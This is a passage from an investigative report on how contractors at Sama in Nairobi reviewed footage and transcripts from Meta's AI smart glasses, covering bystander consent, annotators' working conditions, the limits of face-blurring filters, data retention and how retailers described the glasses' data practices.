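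His girlfriend didn't accept any terms, and the advice about sharing doesn't help her because she wasn't sharing anything. She has no log to check. She may not have noticed the glasses, or the capture light if it came on for that single picture. She will probably never learn that the picture exists unless he tells her that the assistant suddenly started talking about damp.

Meta leaves this to the wearer. According to Sunglass Hut, wearers are responsible for getting people's consent before taking a photo or video, and should not record in private spaces without permission. Carleton University says Meta's guidelines suggest that wearers formally announce when they plan to use the camera, and turn the glasses off in places such as public washrooms.

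These rules are reasonable for filming a birthday party, but they can't work for accidental activations, since nobody can announce a picture they don't know they are about to take. They are not much better for ordinary visual queries at home, where a wearer would have to warn the household before asking about a houseplant. A wearer who doesn't know about the annotators also can't ask anyone to agree to annotators seeing the pictures. A partner who agrees to the glasses being worn in the house has probably agreed to much less than what Meta does with the pictures.

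People at home are also more exposed than strangers on the street. A partner may appear day after day, half asleep, in the bath or in the middle of an argument, and gets used to the glasses, while a passer-by is dressed and appears for a second or two. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, includes intimate partners and other household members among the people whose privacy the glasses can harm. Lawyers later added bystanders to a US class action against Meta, and their complaint alleges more broadly that "[n]o bystanders anywhere had any opportunity to, much less in fact did, consent" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*).

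That is a claim in a lawsuit. It describes the usual case well, because Meta never asks bystanders anything. But "anywhere" is probably too strong, since some partners must have known how the assistant works and not minded.

It would be difficult for Meta to offer people a way to have pictures of themselves deleted. If the woman in Ohio asked Meta to delete every picture of her, Meta would first have to find them. They are stored because of her boyfriend's questions and aren't filed under her name, and according to Sunglass Hut's staff sheet, the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses have no facial recognition. Meta could search for her face, but many people would find that more intrusive than the original picture, and it would not work on copies in which the filter had already blurred her face. It would be simpler not to send pictures from bathrooms and bedrooms to reviewers. Software that can recognise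 houseplants can presumably recognise toilets too, although it would miss some.

### Alexa and Siri in 2019

Contractors had heard similar things through other companies' assistants. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that people reviewing Alexa recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers had listened to intimate bedside conversations. The Guardian then reported the same about Apple's Siri, as UploadVR recalls. The Guardian's source said Siri could also activate by accident, mistaking the sound of a zip for its wake phrase.

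Meta was therefore dealing with a known problem when it gave its assistant a camera in 2024. Camera glasses make the problem worse in some ways. People can wear them anywhere, including the bathroom, while an Echo stays on its shelf. A reviewer can also tell much more from a picture of a naked person than from a few seconds of sound from a bedroom, which may be embarrassing but often doesn't reveal who is there or what is happening.

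After the backlash, Apple made human review of Siri recordings opt-in. A similar setting for Meta AI would help bystanders indirectly, because many wearers would leave it off and reviewers would then not see pictures of them or their families. But the choice would belong to the wearer. If the man in Ohio had agreed to human review when he set up his glasses, the annotator could still have seen his girlfriend without anyone asking her.

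## Sex and pornography, and the workers who had to label them

Workers at Sama also told the newspapers about clips showing sex. PetaPixel quotes one as saying that in some clips "someone is wearing them having sex", referring to the glasses. Workers also described wearers watching pornography while the camera was on. The Decoder writes that several workers described clips of people naked, changing or having sex, but it doesn't give a separate count for each, so it's unclear how many workers saw sex.

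### Did the wearers mean to film it?

Deliberate filming is more plausible in the sex scenes than in the toilet scenes. Some people film themselves having sex, and glasses let them do it without holding a camera. Many people also take their glasses off for sex, so a wearer who kept them on may have meant to film.

But someone who wanted such a video would probably press the capture button or say "Hey Meta, take a video". If Meta keeps its promise about the private gallery, the videos people make on purpose are the least likely to reach the annotators in Nairobi.

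Suppose, to use invented numbers, that wearers record sex a thousand times, 990 times on purpose as an ordinary video and ten times because they forgot to end a Live AI session. Annotators could see only the ten, so every sex scene they saw would have been recorded by mistake, although 99 per cent of the recordings were deliberate. Annotators could therefore be right about the clips they saw and still learn very little about what wearers usually intend.

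A forgotten Live AI session is therefore the most likely source again, though less clearly than for the glasses on the bedside table, because the assistant might well answer something the couple said, which should remind the wearer that it is on. An accidental activation could produce a single explicit picture, but the worker spoke of scenes. The wearer might also have filmed on purpose and later used Meta AI on the finished video, which Meta counts as sharing.

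If a couple film themselves and the wearer starts the video by voice, Meta may store a recording of the command and of whatever else the microphones pick up at that moment. A reviewer may hear that recording even if the couple keep the video to themselves. Starting the video with the button would avoid this.

The partner is more exposed than the wearer in all these cases, because the clip shows the partner's face and body but perhaps only the wearer's hands. An annotator could not easily tell whether the partner had agreed to a private film or did not know about the camera.

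### Pornography on a screen

Recordings of pornography playing on a wearer's phone or laptop are almost certainly incidental, since the wearer has little reason to film something already on the device. The camera points roughly where the wearer is looking, so anything that starts it will capture the screen.

Accidental activation is a more plausible explanation here, because one frame is enough to show what somebody is watching. Speech in the film could conceivably start the assistant, as television programmes sometimes activate smart speakers. Or the wearer might start Live AI to ask about a phone setting, forget to end the session and open a pornographic site ten minutes later.

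The performers usually made the film for an audience, so an annotator who sees it does them little additional harm, unless it was a leaked private video. The clip could harm the wearer more, because it shows what kind of pornography they watch, which may reveal their sexual orientation. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives special protection to information about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. Blurring the performers' faces wouldn't protect the wearer, whose face isn't in the picture. A name in a notification on the screen could still identify the wearer.

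### What Meta's promises cover

The sex scenes would contradict Meta's promise about private photos and videos only if some had come straight from a private gallery. They could all have come from Live AI, which the promise doesn't cover, or from videos that wearers gave to the assistant.

The former Meta employees who said that sensitive material should stay out of training did not say whether software or annotators were supposed to remove it. If software was supposed to remove it before the clips reached Sama, the workers saw what the software missed. If annotators were supposed to remove it, they had to look at each sensitive clip to exclude it, and the workers were describing the system as Meta designed it.

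Meta could therefore keep every sex scene out of its training data and still have people in Nairobi watching them. To prevent that, Meta would have to remove the scenes before the clips reach the annotators.

### Working at Sama

The Sama workers told the newspapers that their shifts lasted about ten hours. People in the footage would probably want the office cameras and the phone ban, because both help prevent leaks.

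The confidentiality agreements also discourage annotators from talking about the work itself. A narrower agreement could forbid them to describe an identifiable person but let them tell a spouse, a doctor or a union that they had spent the day looking at strangers having sex. The Data Labelers Association, which organises such workers in Kenya, is campaigning against strict agreements across the industry, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026).

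For a later account, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Sama employee under the pseudonym Grace, who worked nights until the redundancies of April 2026. Grace arrived at ten in the evening, checked in with a biometric scan and started Zoho, which Sama used to track attendance. A second system, Meta's, recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity until she logged off at six.

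That makes eight hours, while the newspapers' sources said ten, perhaps because they worked on other teams or counted differently. Arends says that Sama supplied people for Meta's AI, including the glasses, but not whether Grace herself labelled footage from them. Grace remembers her team's task queue emptying the night the Swedish article came out, which suggests her work was at least closely related.

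Grace earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230. If she worked five nights a week, that comes to roughly $1.30 an hour. "It wasn’t really enough but it was something," she said.

### Whether an annotator could refuse

PetaPixel reports that some workers felt unable to refuse assignments. One told the newspapers that anyone who starts asking questions is "gone". The remark shows what this worker expected, but it doesn't by itself show that Sama dismissed anyone for asking questions. "Gone" could also mean moved to another project.

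Grace's account makes the fear more understandable. After the article appeared, she said, Sama began looking for whoever had talked to the reporters, and staff heard the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you." This is the word of one anonymous former employee, and neither Sama nor Meta responded to Arends. The warning also concerned talking to journalists, which an employer would punish more readily than questioning a supervisor. Still, annotators who needed the job had good reason not to risk finding out what Sama would punish.

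None of the published accounts states whether an annotator could skip or report a sex scene. It would be simple to build a button that marks a clip as sensitive and removes it from the queue, and Meta could then delete the recording. The annotator would still see the first few seconds but wouldn't have to study the rest.

Such a button also helps only if annotators aren't penalised for using it. Suppose an annotator has to finish 400 clips in a ten-hour shift, or one every 90 seconds. Suppose also that reporting a sex scene means finding a supervisor, which takes three minutes, or the time for two clips. Ten reports would put the annotator 20 clips behind, which is five per cent of the target. If bonuses or contracts depend on the target, most people will draw the boxes instead of reporting the clip. A fair system would count a reported clip as a finished one.

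These figures are invented too, but Grace's description suggests that Meta could have changed the real ones. She said that everything except time tracking ran on Meta's software. If so, Meta probably decided whether annotators could report a clip and how a report affected their productivity figures. It would also be able to count the reports and so roughly estimate how often sexual material reached Nairobi.

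### The same pressure elsewhere in the industry

Evidence from other Kenyan workplaces suggests that productivity targets can make it hard for workers to refuse tasks. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, published *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* in 2026. It draws on interviews and a confidential survey of workers sent through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups.

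According to these workers, software scored them on measures such as tasks completed per hour, errors, decision speed and idle time. Employers used the scores to decide on shifts, bonuses, contract renewals and discipline. A worker called Vivian in the article said that even a small drop in productivity, or a disagreement with an automated quality check, could affect her bonus and job security. Employers could also put workers "on the bench", suspending them without pay but requiring them to stay available. Vivian's employer benched her and never called her back.

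AlgorithmWatch doesn't give the number of respondents or any percentages, so the survey can't show how common any of this is. Workers who join such groups and answer the survey may also have more complaints than their colleagues. The article is mostly about content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Vivian and another worker had worked at "a major US-based outsourcing firm in Nairobi". That description would fit Sama, but AlgorithmWatch doesn't name the company, and nothing in the article concerns Meta's glasses.

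The same caution applies to the evidence on how labeling sexual material affects workers. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company and then started a second job, writing sexual messages on behalf of chatbots. "It fractured a lot of things for me," he said. After months of this work, he had insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and difficulty having sex with his wife.

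Asia handled pornography all day, and the second job may have contributed to his illness. An annotator on the glasses project probably saw many more kitchens than sex scenes, and no published account describes a worker who became ill from this footage. But Asia knew every morning what the work would be. An annotator who opens a clip expecting a floor lamp can't prepare for a sex scene, and may feel worse about watching people who don't know they are on camera.

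### Sama's earlier work for Facebook and OpenAI

Sama's staff had complained about distressing material long before the glasses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry dated November 2021 on Sama annotators in Nairobi who labelled graphic sexual and violent text for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and reported lasting psychological trauma.

The moderation work for Meta was much larger. Sama started labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for all of Africa, according to the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish. The moderators saw some of the most graphic material on these services. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university teacher, who goes by Wabe, who had been in the job for only a few weeks when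 he saw his friends' faces.

Former moderators have been in court with Meta and Sama since 2022 over low wages and insufficient mental health support, the American broadcaster WHIO reports. A case brought by 184 of them was still open in April 2026, according to Tech-ish. Meta's lawyers argued that a Kenyan employment court has no jurisdiction over a foreign company and that Meta did not employ the moderators. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the court could hear the claim of unlawful dismissal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The next month, more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union.

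Grace's account is relevant to Meta's second argument. If Meta's software assigned the annotators' tasks and recorded their bathroom breaks, Meta had considerable control over their working day, even though Sama signed their contracts. That doesn't make Meta their legal employer, and the moderators may have worked under a different arrangement.

Sama gave up moderation in 2023. Its chief executive at the time, Wendy Gonzalez, told the BBC that year that she would not have taken on the Facebook work if she had known what it would involve. One reason was the energy it had taken from the company's main business. Sama kept labelling data for Meta and concentrated on computer vision, annotating images and video so that software can recognise what is in them.

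Computer vision work must have looked to Sama like a way to avoid disturbing content, since most of it involves things like cars, shelves and street signs. But it also includes labelling images from camera glasses, which record whatever is in front of the wearer. A company that moderates Facebook knows its workers will see violence and sex, and can plan for it with shorter shifts or counselling. Sama may not have expected such content in a project about recognising household objects, although the 2019 reports about Alexa and Siri should have been a warning.

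### Sama's account of its standards

Sama has long presented itself as an unusually responsible employer. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a non-profit to give digital work to people in poverty, a model known as impact sourcing. It later became a for-profit company but still promised dignified work and living wages, and advertised an "ethical AI supply chain". It also holds a B Corp certificate, which a non-profit awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards.

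Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) tested these claims at three Sama offices in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023. For *The poverty of ethical AI*, they interviewed workers and managers, observed the production floors and read company documents. They found low wages, insecure work, tight discipline and accounts of sexual harassment and exploitation. They also acknowledged that Sama had taken some steps towards decent conditions and had made many changes after seeing their preliminary results.

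The study predates the Swedish interviews by more than two years and covers Sama as a whole, so it is better evidence about the company than about the glasses project, where some of the changes may have helped. Muldoon and colleagues also explain why a supplier like Sama might struggle to do much better. Clients can move this work to another country over small price differences, so a company that pays more or lets people work more slowly risks losing the contract. If that is right, clients such as Meta are better placed than the outsourcing company to improve conditions.

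Sama also said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, and that it wanted them to move on to other jobs within two years. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, asks whether this happened. It did not for Grace, who had been at Sama for more than ten years and described herself as "still stagnant". One employee's experience can't disprove an average, and reporters have a harder time finding people who left for better jobs.

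Sama offered trained counsellors in the office to staff who found the work distressing. Grace didn't trust them because she saw them having lunch with senior managers. The counsellors may have kept every conversation confidential, but an annotator who thinks they could lose their job for asking questions is unlikely to risk telling a counsellor about a sex scene. Outside counsellors, whom staff could see without a manager knowing, would probably have been more useful.

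## Bank cards, visible faces and private questions

Annotators in Nairobi told the newspapers that they had seen bank cards with names on them and faces that Meta's software should have blurred. An annotator who sees a naked stranger usually can't find out who it is, but a named card or a visible face can make that possible. The workers had also read transcripts in which wearers talked to the assistant about crimes and protests, or made sexual remarks about a woman.

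### Bank cards

The workers said the bank cards had come into view by mistake. The Decoder lists the cards alongside nudity and sex scenes. Fortune mentions sensitive financial documents, and Help Net Security mentions bank details. Those descriptions could also cover a statement on a desk or a banking app on a phone.

The glasses can photograph a bank card even when the wearer hasn't forgotten to end a Live AI session. Suppose a woman is buying shoes online, with her card beside the laptop, and asks the assistant whether the shoes on the screen would go with a green coat. The glasses capture one frame, which shows both the shoes and the card. She used the camera on purpose and knew the card was there, but she was thinking about the coat and didn't consider that the card would be in the picture.

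The front of a card often shows the number, expiry date and owner's name, but the security code that most online shops ask for is usually on the back. Someone who saw only one side would therefore often be unable to buy anything with it, although some banks now print everything on the same side. Sama's ban on phones also makes it hard to copy a number, though a person can memorise sixteen digits. A bank can replace a card within days, but nothing can undo the loss of privacy when an annotator sees footage from a bathroom.

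The name on a bank card may matter more than the number, because if the same clip later shows somebody undressing, the annotator may know whose bedroom it is.

### How a filter finds faces, and misses some

Meta's statement to the BBC, as reported in eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*, gives blurred faces as its only example of filtering. Licence plates would be an obvious addition because they have a standard shape. In July, Fortune (2026) described the filter as removing identifying information. Sunglass Hut's staff sheet more cautiously describes steps "to help prevent identifying information from being reviewed". That wording is probably the accurate one, since no known filter of this kind catches everything.

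Meta has not published how its filter works, but most such systems have the same basic design. One example is *BLINDSPOT* (2025), a research system that lets bystanders signal to a camera that they want privacy. A detector draws a box around each face it finds. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, and keeps a face on its list for up to a second after the detector last found it, in case a hand or a door briefly hides it. The system blurs the pixels inside the boxes of the people who need protection. It does not change the rest of the picture, so a face without a box is not blurred.

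The detector gives each candidate region a score for how much it resembles a face, and the developer sets the minimum score at which the software blurs the region. If the minimum is 0.5, a face in the light of a bedside lamp that scores 0.4 stays visible. Lowering the minimum to 0.3 would blur that face, but the software might also blur a round loaf of bread that an annotator was supposed to label.

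*RoboCap-10k* (2026), a paper about a collection of first-person video for training robots, describes the same trade-off. A missed face violates somebody's privacy, but a false detection often hides a hand or the object it is holding, which the robot needs to learn from. Meta has a similar reason not to blur too much, because it wants its annotators to see the objects. It could withhold every picture in which the detector is unsure. It would lose some training material, but the annotators would see fewer faces.

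The former Meta employee's remark about missed faces in difficult light is technically plausible. In a dim room the camera needs a longer exposure, so movement smears the picture, and the sensor adds noise that hides the contrast between eyes and cheeks. A person in front of a bright window may be little more than a silhouette.

The employee said that both faces and bodies become visible when the algorithms miss. This may mean that the filter was also meant to hide naked bodies, or just that the annotators could see people whom the software should have made unrecognisable.

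Faces in first-person video can be hard to detect for reasons besides light. According to *RoboCap-10k*, developers usually train standard face detectors on eye-level photographs, while first-person video shows faces from above, at the distorted edge of a wide lens, behind hands and tools, or blurred by the wearer's head movements. The wearer may also appear in a mirror. Much of this applies to glasses worn at home, where somebody might look down at a partner in bed or glance into the bathroom mirror.

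The researchers therefore trained their own detector on roughly 1,000 hours of footage in which people had marked the faces. In the hardest test cases, they counted a face as found if the detector's box and the correct box had an overlap score of at least 0.3. This is the same scale used for the boxes around the onions, where 1 is a perfect match. A box that only just passes could leave half a face uncovered, so the system enlarges the boxes before blurring them.

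### How many faces get through

Meta has not published a miss rate, but researchers who share first-person video have measured their own. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) contains more than 200 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. To protect bystanders, the researchers ran the widely used face detector RetinaFace on every frame and blurred an ellipse around each face it found. RetinaFace found over 99 per cent of the faces in a sample of 150 typical frames, and over 87 per cent in an audit of about 3,000 of the most difficult cases.

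The first figure, over 99 per cent, is uncertain. If each frame had one face, it means at most one miss in 150 faces, and a detector that normally misses 2 or 3 per cent could get that result by luck. But the difference between easy and difficult pictures is too large to be luck.

An example with invented workloads shows what such rates could mean at Sama. If an annotator opened 200 pictures with one face each in a shift, and the filter missed 1 per cent of the faces, the annotator would see about two unblurred faces that day and 40 in a month of twenty shifts. A team of fifty would see about 2,000 a month.

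Now suppose that 20 of the 200 faces are in dark rooms, where the filter misses 13 per cent, while it still misses 1 per cent of the others. On an average day it would miss 2.6 faces in dark rooms and 1.8 elsewhere. Dark rooms would then account for a tenth of all the faces but almost three fifths of those left visible. People are probably undressed more often in dimly lit rooms than in bright ones, in which case the filter will fail most often in the pictures where hiding faces matters most.

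The misses may also affect some groups more than others. When researchers compared several leading face detectors for *The Visual Experience Dataset*, most did worse on children and on people who were not white. The researchers chose RetinaFace partly because it didn't have this weakness. It is unknown whether Meta's detector does.

Meta's filter could be considerably better than RetinaFace, since the company has far more pictures from glasses to train it on, but it would have to be extraordinarily good for annotators never to see a face. The workers' accounts of visible faces are among the easiest to believe, because even a filter that worked as intended would miss some faces.

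Video gives the filter many frames in which to miss a face. A one-minute clip at 30 frames per second has about 1,800 frames. If somebody is in view throughout and the detector misses 1 per cent of the frames, the face is visible in 18 of them, and an annotator who can pause the clip needs only one of those to see it.

Tracking helps when the detector misses a face only in scattered frames. Because *RoboCap-10k* is recorded video, its software can follow each face forwards and backwards in time and use the frames on either side to cover a face the detector missed. Tracking doesn't work if somebody sits in a dark corner for the whole clip and the detector never finds their face. It can't help with a visual query either, since a single picture has no neighbouring frames.

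### What a face filter leaves in the picture

Even a perfect face filter wouldn't blur a bank card, so Meta would need separate software to find cards, which is fairly easy. Text recognition can pick out the digits, and because the last digit of a card number follows from the others by a fixed formula, a program can rule out about nine in ten other numbers of the same length. But text recognition may fail if the card is at an angle or partly covered by a thumb, even when a person could still read most of the number.

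Letters, prescriptions and payslips are harder because they have no fixed format. They are also often what the wearer is asking about. Reading text aloud is one of the most useful things such an assistant can do for blind people, who have to hold the document in front of the camera. A blind wearer might also deliberately show the camera three cards from a wallet to ask which is the debit card.

A filter could hide the text from the annotator without affecting the wearer, who already has the answer. But then the annotator couldn't check whether the assistant read the letter correctly, and a mistake in a dosage or an amount could do real harm. Meta has to choose between testing this function on customers' letters and keeping them private, but it could avoid most of the problem by using invented letters, which paid testers could crumple, hold upside down and photograph in bad light.

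Blind people already share such pictures with strangers when they choose to. Meta partners with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind and low-vision people with volunteers who help them through live video. According to Sunglass Hut, the app has more than 900,000 blind and low-vision users in over 150 countries, and more than nine million volunteers. A person who calls a volunteer knows that somebody will see the letter, but may ask Meta AI instead because they don't want anyone to see it.

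The room also stays visible. A school certificate on the wall, an address label on a parcel or the view from a window can show where somebody lives. The wearer sees these things every day and may not think of them as private.

People may also disagree about what needs hiding. For *EgoVeil* (2026), ten people wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in their daily lives and recorded about six hours of video in one-minute clips. They then marked everything they wanted the researchers' software to obscure. They looked at selected still frames first, because the researchers feared they would overlook details in a moving clip, and then watched each clip in full for anything else. Even the person who made a recording may have to go through it twice to find what is private. Meta can't ask its customers to do that for every visual query, so its filter has to work from a general list, which will leave out things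 that matter to some people.

According to *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for hiding bystanders from smart glasses, software can recognise people without seeing their faces, from their clothes, build, posture and way of walking. This is a smaller risk at Sama than it would be in a public leak, because an annotator in Nairobi is unlikely to know the people in the footage. But the woman coming out of the shower would probably object to being watched even if nobody could ever identify her, and blurring her face doesn't hide her naked body.

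One way to hide the whole person is to replace everyone in a video with artificial figures, but *MIRAGE* cites a system that takes minutes to process five seconds of video on a powerful graphics processor. That is too slow to run on the glasses themselves. Speed matters less on Meta's servers, where nobody is waiting for the result and only some of the material goes to reviewers. It would be simpler to black people out. Meta has software, such as SAM 3, that can outline objects in a picture, and an annotator can draw a box around a floor lamp without seeing who is standing beside it.

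### What wearers asked the assistant

Annotators were given the transcripts for a different reason, which was to judge whether the assistant answered well. To do that, they had to read the question and often the conversation before it. "Is that legal?" makes sense only if the reviewer knows that the wearer had just asked about blocking a road during a demonstration.

Reviewers need much less information to check simple commands. Meta's help page *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* gives the example of a reviewer who checks whether the glasses actually took a photo. The reviewer has to know what the wearer said and what the glasses did, but nothing about the wearer's opinions or plans. The conversations about crimes and protests probably involved open questions, where the reviewer has to assess the content itself.

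The workers' brief descriptions of the transcripts are easy to overinterpret. Someone asking about a murder may have been listening to a podcast. A question about a protest could come from a participant, an opponent or a driver avoiding the traffic. But an annotator who reads several questions from the same conversation can often tell which. Political opinions, like sexual orientation, are among the categories that European law specially protects.

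The woman the sexual remarks were about was probably not the wearer. It isn't known whether she was in front of the wearer. If she was, and the assistant treated a remark as a question about something in view, an annotator could have received her picture along with the remark.

Some of the words in a recording may be someone else's, not the wearer's. Under Meta's US voice notice, a voice interaction includes "any background sound that happens" while somebody is using the service. A friend across the table complaining about her employer could therefore be recorded too.

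Blurring cannot hide any of this. Changing the pitch of a voice, as Meta does, makes the speaker harder to recognise but leaves the words the same. If a wearer says, "Remind me to ask Linda at the pharmacy on Main Street about my antidepressants," someone who knows Linda may be able to work out who is speaking. Meta also says in the notice that it uses vetted and trained reviewers, and monitored systems that show them only what they need for the task. The notice does not mention removing names or addresses from transcripts.

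Software could replace names with a neutral word, but it would have the same weaknesses as the face filter. It would miss unusual names and remove some words that aren't names. It would also make the review harder, because if a wearer says "call Linda" and the glasses call Lena, the reviewer needs both names to spot the mistake.

### How long Meta keeps voice recordings

Until spring 2025, owners in the United States could use voice commands without letting Meta store the recordings. Meta emailed customers that April to say it was removing this option, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) explains that owners who don't want any recordings stored have since had to give up voice commands.

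Meta's limits of a year for ordinary recordings and 90 days for accidental activations were already in the notice that took effect on 29 April 2025. Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* quotes that notice.

Meta's 90-day period for deleting accidental recordings starts when its systems detect the mistake. Gizchina writes that accidental activations "are deleted after 90 days", which could be misread as 90 days after the recording. If the glasses wrongly started recording on 1 March and the systems detected this on 1 June, Meta would have until 30 August to delete the recording, six months after it was made. Most detections are probably much faster.

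Deleting a recording also can't undo a review. Meta promises to stop using deleted recordings to improve its products, but an annotator may have listened to one before the user deleted it.

Meta reasonably wants the assistant to understand every dialect. If only a few enthusiasts agreed to storage, and most were young men in California, the assistant might get worse at understanding a grandmother in Louisiana. That is a reason to collect varied recordings, which Meta could also do by asking people or paying them.

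Meta's rules for the older Ray-Ban Stories show that its glasses can work without compulsory storage of voice recordings. According to Meta's US notice of July 2025, owners can turn off this storage and still use voice controls. Meta then deletes each recording immediately after processing it, and no reviewer hears it.

In India the newer glasses come with a similar choice. Under Meta's Indian notice, which took effect on the same day as the American one, storage of voice recordings is off unless wearers turn it on. Meta stores transcripts by default, but wearers can turn this off too. Meta repeats its argument about dialects in the notice, here as a reason for people to agree to storage. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Indian notice mostly describes voice controls and mentions the Meta AI service only for residents of the United States. An assistant that holds conversations may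 have to keep more data for a while than one that only follows commands such as playing the next song, but it wouldn't need to keep a question about a protest for a year to answer it.

Since September 2026, wearers have had more control over their pictures than over their words. That month Meta began letting them opt out of having visual data from the glasses used for AI training, as Bell reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (2026). According to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), turning off the setting "Store visual data from AI experiences" prevents Meta from storing pictures from visual queries and Live AI, and people from reviewing them. The assistant may then be less able to remind the wearer of things it has seen.

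This would keep the woman's card and the shoes away from annotators if she had changed the setting before she asked about the coat, because the setting doesn't affect material that Meta has already processed. It also doesn't cover voice interactions or the AI's text descriptions of pictures. A reviewer could still read her question, and Meta could discard the picture of her desk but keep a description of the bank card beside the laptop.

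## The newspapers' own pair of glasses: what buyers were told and what was sent

In autumn 2025 the newspapers' reporters visited ten shops in Stockholm and Gothenburg and asked what happens to the glasses' data. Some staff told them that the glasses share nothing with Meta. The reporters then bought a pair, connected it to the phone app and declined to share extra data. They found that the assistant would not interpret pictures without an internet connection. They also saw the app's traffic going to Meta servers in Luleå, in northern Sweden, and in Denmark.

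### What the shop staff got wrong

The staff's answer would have been roughly right for a photo taken with the capture button, which stays in the owner's gallery unless the owner shares it. Someone who heard this in training could easily apply it to everything the glasses do. But it is wrong about the assistant, and even about glasses whose owner never talks to the assistant. In its European privacy policy for the glasses, Meta describes "Essential Data" that they send automatically, such as whether Bluetooth and the sensors work. If the glasses crash, this data also includes a log of how the wearer was using them just before.

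Ten shops are too few to show how often customers hear this. But a customer who asked the right question could still be misinformed at the counter, and many buyers will never look any further.

Staff at Sunglass Hut, a chain that belongs to EssilorLuxottica, now have a better answer. In their question-and-answer sheet, the chain acknowledges that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI. But it also advises staff to acknowledge a customer's concern honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED" as the customer grows more confident. Neither topic has much to do with the concern, because contractors don't see gallery photos and the light doesn't show where a picture goes. Staff could say just as briefly that Meta doesn't get the photos customers take for themselves, but does get the picture when they ask the assistant about something, and that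 a person may look at it.

A wrong assurance in a shop could also be illegal. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?*, an article on the US lawsuit against Meta, points to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading statements and omissions. The directive applies to anyone who sells to consumers, so a shop could be responsible for what its staff say even if Meta wrote the training material.

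### What the test proves

The offline test shows that the assistant needs a connection. Under Meta's policy, the company collects photos and videos when a wearer asks the assistant about what they see, so the connection can't be only for checking the owner's account while the phone does the recognition. The picture has to leave the phone before the assistant can answer, and the reporters could not have prevented this by answering "no" during setup.

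The traffic is harder to interpret because apps normally encrypt what they send. Someone watching the connection can see which servers the phone contacts and how much it uploads, but not what the data contains. Some of the traffic to Luleå and Denmark may have been Essential Data. One way to tell Essential Data from a picture would be to ask the assistant about a kitchen and see whether the phone immediately uploads several hundred kilobytes, about the size of a compressed picture. A status report would need only a few kilobytes.

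The server locations don't show who can see the pictures. Meta runs large data centres in both places, and an annotator in Nairobi could open a picture stored in Luleå. There would be no way to tell from the phone whether anyone had opened it.

The test therefore doesn't show that anything from this pair of glasses reached Sama, which would have been very hard to show. Suppose the reporters had asked the assistant about the same blue garden gnome a thousand times, and that Meta sends one picture in a thousand to reviewers. The chance that at least one picture of the gnome reached a reviewer would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but that reviewer might work for another contractor. An annotator at Sama would also have had to notice the gnome and break a confidentiality agreement to mention it, so the reporters would have learned almost nothing if nobody had reported one.

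European owners can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and ask who has received it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that the company must normally name the actual recipients if asked. A Swedish owner could therefore ask Meta whether Sama had received any of their pictures. The answer would depend on how well Meta keeps its records, but it would cover where the pictures went after they reached Meta, which a test on the phone can't show.

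### What a careful reader of the terms would learn

Meta's AI terms, which allow human review, also advise users not to share information they don't want the AI to use and keep. This advice makes more sense for a chatbot, where users type every word themselves, than for a camera that also captures whatever is nearby.

The separate privacy policy for the glasses is less clear about human review. In the US version, Meta mentions "trained reviewers" only in the section on voice, not where it describes using pictures to improve its products. MediaLaws points out the same gap. It also writes that the terms don't warn users against sharing sensitive information, which is true of the glasses policy it quotes but not of the AI terms. A buyer would have to read both documents together.

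Brian Hall, an American privacy lawyer, expected that a close reading of the privacy policy would find nothing explicitly ruling out human review. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, quotes this as a reason Meta's legal liability is uncertain. Such an omission may help Meta in court, but it is weak evidence that buyers knew about the review, because few people would conclude from it that contractors may look at their pictures.

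Meta has been much clearer elsewhere. Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues* quotes an FAQ about the early version of visual queries, then called Look and Ask, in which Meta wrote that it stores all photos processed with AI and would use them to train its AI "with help from trained reviewers". If Meta had shown wearers this sentence before they first asked about a picture, it would have a far stronger case that they knew people might review their photos.

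### Different policies in different countries

Meta says it may do different things with a picture depending on where the owner lives. The versions of the glasses policy below took effect between October 2025 and October 2026. Iceland follows the same data protection law as Sweden, so the Icelandic version is probably close to the Swedish one.

| Version | In force from | Pictures sent to Meta AI | Voice recordings |
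|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 October 2025 | Meta may use them to improve its products and AI models | Meta stores them by default |
| Iceland | 5 March 2026 | Meta uses them to provide the service and does not list product improvement | The wearer chooses whether Meta stores them for improvement |
| Canada | 29 June 2026 | Meta may use them to improve its products and AI models | Meta stores them by default |
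| United Kingdom | 12 October 2026 | Meta may use them to improve its products, including its AI | The wearer chooses, but Meta uses the transcripts anyway |

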